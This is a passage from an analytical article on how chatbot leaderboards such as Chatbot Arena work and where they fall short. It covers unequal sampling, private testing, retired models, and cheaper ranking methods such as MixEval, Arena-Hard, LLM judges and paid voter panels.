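The platform decides how often each model appears, which affects both the precision of its score and how much data its developer receives. For each company, Singh and colleagues found the highest share of a day's battles that any one of its models had appeared in: 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small startup.

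These daily peaks exaggerate the usual differences because each is the highest of many noisy daily rates. If the 5,800 scraped battles were spread evenly over three months, there would be about 65 a day. A model that always had a 10% chance of appearing would then reach nearly 20% on its luckiest day. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 3.3% and 34%.

LMArena responded that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of the best models. This makes sense for a free service that needs people to keep coming back, but it departs from the sampling formula in the platform's 2024 paper, which favours pairs whose results are still uncertain. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the platform was using that formula.

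Weighting the battles can keep unequal sampling from biasing the scores, but a model with a tenth as many battles as a rival still has a margin of error roughly three times as wide.

The two sides also disagreed about how much data open models receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%. They put the combined share of 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, at 29.7%, and that of fully open-source models at 8.9%. LMArena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out Llama and Gemma, and said the correct share was 40.9%. The researchers' two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models count as open.

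Developers who run their own models for the arena can keep every prompt sent to those models. Developers whose models run on another company's servers may have to rely on public data releases or ask the platform for 20% of the data involving their models. Developers can also collect more prompts by submitting more private versions. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

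### Retired models

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. They called all 205 "silently deprecated". Inactivity affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

Retiring models can harm a ranking by breaking the chains of shared opponents that the Bradley–Terry model uses to compare models that have never met. Suppose A and B have met only each other, and C and D have met only each other. Adding 100 points to both A and B would not change the predicted result of any match played, so we cannot tell from the votes whether A is stronger than C. The scores are finite only if, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

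The researchers simulated 2,000 battles among seven models. The fitted order was correct when most pairs could meet, but when they allowed only a few pairings, the bottom four models came out in the wrong order. The simulation shows that this error is possible, but not that it has happened on Chatbot Arena. The platform keeps a retired model's old battles in the calculation, and these still connect the remaining models.

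A more likely problem is that a retired model's record dates from a time when visitors asked for different things. For example, as prompts in languages other than English became more common, a model that was unusually good at Russian would have benefited only if it was still in the arena.

They illustrated the risk with four simulated models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on the first task, and the next 1,000 were mostly on the second. Retiring D halfway through left D and A too low in the final ranking and B and C too high. The reversal between B and D is drastic, whereas GPT-4's lead over Llama-2-70b in LMSYS's topic comparison changed only in size, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its likely size.

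### Training on arena data

Even without private testing, access to arena prompts could help a developer prepare for the next month's prompts. Among the conversations sent to Cohere, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. Most prompts were new, but a developer could also learn from the old ones which topics and formats to expect.

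To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training data that came from arena battles. They tested the three models on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult arena prompts. GPT-4o chose between each model's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
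|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena replied that this gain is not evidence about Chatbot Arena scores, because Arena-Hard is a static test graded by a language model, with no human votes. LMArena is right about the number, since nobody can convert it into arena points without collecting real visitors' votes on the three models.

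The improvement is still too large to be chance, and some of it would plausibly carry over to human voters. But the experiment cannot show whether arena prompts in particular caused it. The rest of the training data came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. A fourth model trained on ordinary conversations from another chatbot might have improved just as much.

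Singh and colleagues interpreted the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the models had adapted narrowly to the arena. But training on conversations is unlikely to improve the academic knowledge that MMLU tests. New chatbot requests from outside the arena would have been a better test of overfitting.

### What the platform changed

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's rules as they stood in October 2026.

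| Recommendation in 2025 | Rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score and allow no withdrawals | Scores of unreleased models stay private, and developers may withdraw them |
| Cap private versions, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap; the number depends on the platform's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quota for any category |
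| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments for user experience and the ranking's integrity |
| List every retired model | Public list of all models retired from battles |

Only the last recommendation became policy. LMArena had promised less than the researchers wanted, and it kept most of its promises. It now tells all developers in its rules that they may test several versions, and its public list shows which models are retired.

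Its third promise was to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's changelog records a "preliminary" label from 18 September 2025. The label covers any model with private votes, however many models its developer tested, but the rules now require only "enough" fresh votes, with no stated number. The rules also include no statement that the platform discards the private votes. If it kept 3,000 of them and removed the label after 2,000 fresh ones, a score that was initially 11 points too high would still be about 7 points too high.

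The platform made other changes that it had not listed in its reply. In July 2025 it revised how it weights battles, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties. After the Llama 4 episode, it tightened its rules to require that a model joining the leaderboard shortly before release be identical to the released one. This addresses the Maverick problem directly, though a developer can still tune the released model to please arena voters.

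Unequal access to data has changed less. Arena still gives developers conversation data from their private tests, so a company that tests more versions can learn more about the visitors. Developers can also buy data samples through the paid evaluation service.

Outsiders still cannot check how much private testing occurs. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models in the platform's first two years, alongside more than 400 public models, but that total does not show how many versions were tested before any particular launch. The two 2026 studies of extra entries used published scores and released votes, so neither could count the private versions or measure current sampling shares. Another scrape of the live site could estimate both.

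As a more direct remedy, Yang and Chen suggest that the platform could ask each developer how many candidates it tested and request a record showing that it fixed the list before seeing any results. The platform could then publish how many hidden versions a developer could have tested without invalidating its model's lead. A stricter alternative is to use one set of votes to choose the version and another to score it.

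## Cheaper methods tested against arena rankings

Many developers cannot get dozens of private arena tests, or do not want to wait for the votes. Researchers have therefore built cheaper tests to predict the arena's ranking. They usually check a new test by running it on models the arena has already ranked and comparing the two rankings. If the rankings match closely, a developer can run the test on a new model and skip the voting.

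The usual measure of the match is Spearman's rank correlation. If $n$ models have no tied ranks and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It equals 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated orders give values around 0.

### MixEval

The MixEval project of Ni and colleagues uses a three-step method that is meant to combine realistic questions with the reliable grading of an exam. The estimate that an arena evaluation costs $2,936 comes from the same project.

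To find out what people ask, the researchers first searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for sentences that looked like user queries. They had the chatbot Vicuna pick out about 20,000 candidates, asked GPT-4 to label them more accurately, and trained Vicuna on the labels. The trained version found two million queries, and GPT-4 Turbo filtered out those that were not real queries or did not call for a text answer.

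Most of these queries have no answer key, so the second step replaces each one with a similar question that has one. A program converts each query, and each question in 18 existing benchmarks, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the question closest to each query. Nearly a third of the resulting 4,000 questions come from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and about a fifth come from MMLU.

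In the third step, GPT-3.5 Turbo grades each response against the known answer. It identifies which option the tested model chose, or checks whether a free-form answer matches the key. It only has to recognise a correct answer, not decide which of two essays is better.

The best models already scored about 88% on MixEval, so the researchers also made MixEval-Hard, a set of 1,000 harder questions. A question counts as hard if many models get it wrong, with more weight given to mistakes by accurate models. The selection also keeps the mix of topics close to MixEval's.

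In May 2024, MixEval correlated at 0.93 with arena scores and MixEval-Hard at 0.96, about ten points better than the best existing benchmark. Running MixEval took 6% of the time and money needed to run MMLU. The matching step seems to matter, because questions drawn at random from the same benchmarks in the same proportions gave a clearly lower correlation.

MixEval is also much easier to repeat than an arena. Anyone can rerun the same questions, and making a new version from other web queries takes less than a minute. Ni and colleagues tested five models on five versions, any two of which differed in about 85% of their questions. A model's score typically varied by 0.36 percentage points. This variation is small compared with the gaps between strong and weak models, but four of the five models averaged between 79.3% and 80.6%, so a new version could easily change their order.

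New versions also do less to prevent contamination than one might expect from the 85% figure. Every version draws on the same published benchmarks, so a model that has memorised them has seen the answers to all versions. Ni and colleagues plan to add newly released benchmarks to the pool, which would help as long as those stayed out of training data.

### How a high correlation can hide wrong answers

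Suppose ten models form five pairs of close rivals. The pairs are 100 arena points apart, but the two models within each pair differ by only 5 points. A cheap test puts the pairs in the right order but reverses the two models within each pair. Each model is then one place off, so $\sum d^2$ is 10 and the rank correlation is 1 − 60/990, or 0.94. That is slightly higher than MixEval's correlation, even though the test is worse than a coin toss for a developer choosing between two close rivals.

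The same kind of failure looks less serious when there are more models.

| Number of models | Correlation with every close pair reversed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.98 |
| 34 | 0.99 |

In MixEval's own results, the correlation with arena scores depends heavily on the range of models compared. Ni and colleagues list 34 models that also had arena scores in late May 2024. The correlation is much lower when calculated separately for groups of similar models.

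| Models, by arena rank | Arena scores | Correlation with MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 927 to 1287 | 0.97 |
| 11th to 22nd | 1102 to 1156 | 0.78 |
| Top four | 1248 to 1287 | 0.20 |

Among the top four models, the ordinary MixEval has a correlation of −0.6 with the arena. Four models is a very small sample, and the arena's own order was uncertain, since only 2 points separated second place from third. But a developer with a leading model wants to compare it with these rivals, and a correlation over all 34 models is poor evidence that MixEval can do that.

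A high overall correlation can also hide a large error in one model's rank. Claude 3 Haiku ranked tenth of the 34 models on the arena but nineteenth on MixEval-Hard, just behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its arena rating was 76 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, which corresponds to winning about 61% of battles between them.

MixEval-Hard is still good value for estimating roughly where a model ranks. With 1,000 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Among these models, one percentage point corresponds to roughly 8 arena points, so the margin is about 25 arena points, similar to the margin from 750 arena votes. This margin covers only the chance involved in choosing questions, not errors like the one about Haiku.

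### Arena-Hard: real prompts and a model as judge

MixEval contains few requests like "write a cover letter" because they have no answer key. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped build Chatbot Arena, kept real arena prompts and replaced the voters with an LLM judge.

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 prompts selected from 200,000 arena prompts. The researchers removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities it had, such as being specific, requiring expert knowledge or involving several parts. The researchers kept prompts with at least six points from topics with high average scores, and took two prompts from each of 250 topics. Sorting the prompts cost about $500, or $45 with a cheaper model.

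The judge compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with an answer from an early version of GPT-4. It first writes its own solution, then rates its preference between the two answers on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, for a total of 1,000 judgements that cost about 20 dollars.

On 20 leading models from April 2024, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.93 with the arena's English ranking. The 98.6% correlation in the Arena-Hard paper's summary comes from a more favourable comparison, which applied style control to both rankings and used only the arena's hard English prompts.

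Li and colleagues warn that a test can correlate well with the arena and still fail to tell similar models apart, so they also counted the pairs of models whose confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-bench had a correlation of 0.90 with the arena, almost as high as Arena-Hard's, but it separated only 43 of the 190 pairs. Arena-Hard separated 166 and the arena itself 163.

A method can separate models clearly and still rank them in the wrong order. A single judge that applies the same standard every time produces little random variation, so its margins of error are narrow even if the standard is bad. Li and colleagues had four models judge the same answers.

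| Judge | Pairs clearly separated | Correlation with the arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% | 0.71 |

As a judge, Llama 3 70B separated about as many model pairs as Gemini 1.5 Pro but agreed with human voters much less. In wisdom-of-crowds terms, replacing the crowd with one judge removes much of the independent noise but leaves that judge's bias. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than voters did and Anthropic's lower. Combining its verdicts with Gemini's reduced this bias and raised the correlation to 0.97.

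### Auto-Arena: models write the questions too

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes people from the process entirely. A language model writes 40 questions for each pair of competitors, covering areas such as coding and roleplay. The competitors debate each question in three rounds, in which they answer, criticise each other's answers and ask follow-up questions meant to expose weaknesses. Five highly ranked models from other families read the debate and vote, then read each other's verdicts and may change their votes before the majority decides.

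Auto-Arena's rankings had a correlation ($\rho$) with the arena's of 0.917 on nine models and 0.921 on 15. On the nine models, the correlation fell to 0.867 without debates and 0.883 without the judges' discussion. These differences are small. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise correct ranking of nine models lowers $\rho$ by 0.017, so removing the debates lowered it by as much as about three such swaps, and removing the discussion by as much as about two. With so few models, the margin of error around 0.917 extends from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

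The comparison with other tests is just as uncertain. Arena-Hard's correlation is 0.857 here, compared with 0.93 in its own paper. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.857 is possible with seven models but not with nine, so the Arena-Hard figure probably covers fewer models than Auto-Arena's.

Discussion raised the chance of two judges agreeing from 53% to 64%, close to the 67% for human judges on MT-bench. The experiments on social influence showed that people who see each other's answers can come to agree without becoming more accurate. The higher correlation with the arena's ranking is a small sign that discussion also improved the verdicts, if that ranking is right.

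### LLM judges and newer models

These correlations all come from models of 2023 and 2024. For newer systems, the most direct evidence about LLM judges comes from a specialised arena. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 105 researchers who had written AI papers to compare literature reviews on topics they knew. People wrote some of the reviews, and nine AI systems, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the rest. The experts judged coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. When they compared a human review with an AI review and picked a winner on overall usefulness, they chose the human review 77% of the time.

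The researchers then saved about 3,000 expert judgements as a versioned dataset, LitReviewBench. Anyone can recompute the ranking from the same votes, which solves one of the reproducibility problems of a live arena. But the votes cannot be used to rank a system that was not in the original battles. Adding a new system requires either more experts or a judge that can replace them.

A plain LLM judge seemed to match the experts' rankings poorly. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B judged 500 of the battles, and its ranking for overall usefulness had a reported correlation of only 0.467 with the experts'. The researchers found that LLM judges agreed with each other about 75% of the time even where they disagreed with experts, which suggests that the judges share biases.

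Most of the disagreement was over the human reviews, which experts ranked first and the judge ranked eighth out of ten. In the published ratings, experts and the judge put the nine AI systems in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.97 and only two swaps between neighbours. Both swaps favoured a Qwen system, as would be expected if the judge preferred its own model family, but two swaps could easily be chance. The nine systems also spanned more than 1,000 rating points, so the high correlation has the same weakness as MixEval's.

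The judge's correlation with the experts rose to 0.792 when the researchers showed it similar battles with the experts' verdicts, along with research gaps identified in human-written reviews. Randomly chosen examples helped less, so the choice of examples mattered. This calibrated judge is cheap to run, but it may penalise good reviews that do not follow the conventions of the experts whose verdicts it was shown.

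### Answer order

Many LLM judges favour an answer because of its position, whether first or second. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 65,208 verdicts from LLM judges. In one extreme case, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgements, even though it was shown the same two answers in both orders.

The standard remedy for position bias, which Arena-Hard also uses, is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the verdicts. This stops the bias from favouring one model, but it can still hide real differences in quality. If the judge picks the first answer both times, each model gets one win, and the result counts as a tie even if one answer is much better.

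Liu and colleagues worked out how much this weakens the judge's response to quality. Let $D$ be the probability that it picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. For answers of nearly equal quality,

$$\text{sensitivity after averaging} \approx (1 - D^2) \times \text{true sensitivity}$$

If the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.8 and only 36% of the judge's sensitivity remains. Random clicking by arena visitors has a similar effect. In one dataset, averaging left Llama 4 Scout with 54% of the sensitivity it had after a full correction. The median for the dataset's 15 judges was 93%, so most lost little sensitivity.

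With a single judge, this shrinking does not by itself change the order of the models. It matters more when researchers combine several judges and give more weight to the sensitive ones, because they may underweight a judge that recognises quality well but has a strong position bias. OSCAR avoids this by estimating each judge's sensitivity and position bias together. It also estimates the judge's preferences for long answers and for models from its own family.

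On MT-bench, OSCAR ranked GPT-4 first, in agreement with 1,689 human votes. The analysis without a position term ranked Claude v1 first, but its ranking of six models still had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking.

### HUMAINE: a paid panel

Another alternative keeps human voters but controls who they are. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by Prolific. Prolific recruits people for paid research, so it has a commercial interest in showing that panels of recruited voters matter.

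HUMAINE recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, balanced across 22 groups, each defined by country and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants chose their own topics and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. The median conversation had six turns, compared with an average of 1.3 in Chatbot Arena's early data. A language model warned careless participants, and anyone with three warnings had to leave.

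To get from this panel to the general population, the researchers estimate a general strength $\theta$ for each model and an adjustment $u$ for each group's tastes. They then weight the adjustments by each group's share of the population:

$$\theta_{\text{population}} = \theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\bar u_{\text{age}} + \bar u_{\text{ethnicity}} + \bar u_{\text{politics}}\right)$$

Here each $\bar u$ is the weighted average for one characteristic. If older people like a model less and the panel has too few of them, the weighting lowers the model's score. Chatbot Arena cannot make this correction because it has no data on its voters' ages.

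Rankings varied most with age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of each difference must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had similar scores. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should affect all three figures about equally, and the larger difference for age is probably real. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

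Participants earned £9 an hour and typically took 15 minutes, so each comparison cost about £2.25 in pay, dozens of times Ni and colleagues' 5 cents. But a paid panel can be very fast. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people tested OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models in nearly 2,900 conversations within a day of their release. At the same rate, their pay would come to about £6,500. Each model had roughly 1,100 comparisons, which Bhatia says is enough to place it in a tier but not to determine its exact rank.

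Some of HUMAINE's results match the open arena's. Claude Fable 5 was near the top of HUMAINE in July 2026 and led the arena in early September. But Claude Opus 4.8 was below 27th place on HUMAINE, while an older version, Opus 4.6, was second on the arena in September. The versions and settings differ, so comparing these two ranks doesn't directly test the effect of the voters, but a gap that wide suggests the choice of voters and conversations affects the rankings.

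Fewer than 3% of HUMAINE's conversations involved requests for technical help, whereas arena prompts lean towards technical subjects. Bhatia uses this to explain why the three GPT-5.6 models ranked only 27th, 36th and 38th out of 54 despite strong results on coding and security tests. On everyday questions, about 40% of votes on task performance were ties, so tone and depth often decided the overall winner. When the GPT-5.6 models lost, participants complained that the models' answers were brief or lacked warmth.

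Even a perfectly representative sample keeps any bias that most of the population shares, such as overrating long answers.

### SEAL Showdown: votes during ordinary use

Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, collects votes differently for its own leaderboard. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the voters as registered users of a chat application who occasionally receive two answers instead of one while working, including one from the model they were already using. They can skip the comparison before seeing either answer, and each person may have only one account.

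The voters are contributors to Scale AI's Outlier platform, according to *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025). They are not paid to vote, but the application gives them free access to leading models. They come from more than 100 countries, but their median age is 31, only 7% are 55 or older, and 89% are classed as having at least some university education. They are therefore far from a cross-section of the public, although Gu calls the rankings representative of a global user base. HUMAINE's results on age suggest that such a young group could produce a noticeably different ranking from the general population's.

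Showdown chooses a pool of informative model pairs using the formula from Chatbot Arena's 2024 paper, then compares a pair when someone is already using one of the models in it. It adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated waiting with careful thought.

These adjustments can matter more than the choice of voters. HUMAINE, whose voters were quite different from Showdown's, ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* analysis of GPT-5, Showdown had the model tied for first in November 2025 without style control, but 12th of 22 with it.

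Both panels ranked the reasoning version of GPT-5 low. On Showdown, its default setting came 19th and its highest reasoning setting 21st, even though capability benchmarks favoured the highest setting. To check whether this was because people were voting in the middle of ordinary work, Scale AI asked annotators to write prompts specifically for comparing models. GPT-5 still lost most of its battles against 11 of 12 opponents. On HUMAINE, it ranked 42nd of 54 in July 2026.

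Scale AI does not give outsiders the votes behind its Showdown rankings, and it waits at least 60 days before sharing similar data. This makes it harder for developers to tune their models to Showdown, but nobody outside the company can recompute the rankings. HUMAINE publishes its dataset, so outsiders can recompute its rankings, but developers can also tune their models to it more easily.

### When the arena is the answer key

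Researchers who evaluate a cheaper method by its agreement with the arena treat the arena's rankings as correct. If arena visitors overrate long answers, a judge with the same bias will look more accurate than one without it. Trying several judges and keeping the one that agrees best with the arena can therefore select for a shared bias.

Arena-Hard had this problem with length before its developers added style control. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8. But style control would not help if the same confident mistake impressed both the judge and the voters.

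MixEval grades against known answers, so it does not reward padding or confidence. Its rankings match the arena's only to the extent that people prefer the models that know more. That was broadly true of models from early 2024, when the strongest and weakest were hundreds of arena points apart. The results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 suggest it is less true of recent models, at least in everyday conversation. Petrova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the other direction, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first on HUMAINE but only 13th on HELM, a collection of standard benchmarks.

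Ni and colleagues' own data provide some evidence of this limit. They tested models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The two sets of MixEval scores had a correlation of 0.95, which they take as a sign that people's preferences depend mainly on abilities from the earlier stage of training. But MixEval measures mostly knowledge and reasoning, so it could miss much of what the later stage adds, such as tone and helpfulness, and would be of little use to a developer working on those qualities.

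A cheap test can also predict arena rankings less well once developers optimise for it. In a training experiment, Singh and colleagues sharply raised a model's Arena-Hard score, but human voters might not have noticed the same improvement.

A better check would be to finalize the test first, then compare its results with arena votes on models released afterwards. Researchers could report how often the test and the arena agree on which model is better when their arena ratings are 10, 20 or 50 points apart, using only pairs the arena can rank reliably. Developers could then see whether the test is accurate enough for their decision, which a single correlation over all models cannot show.
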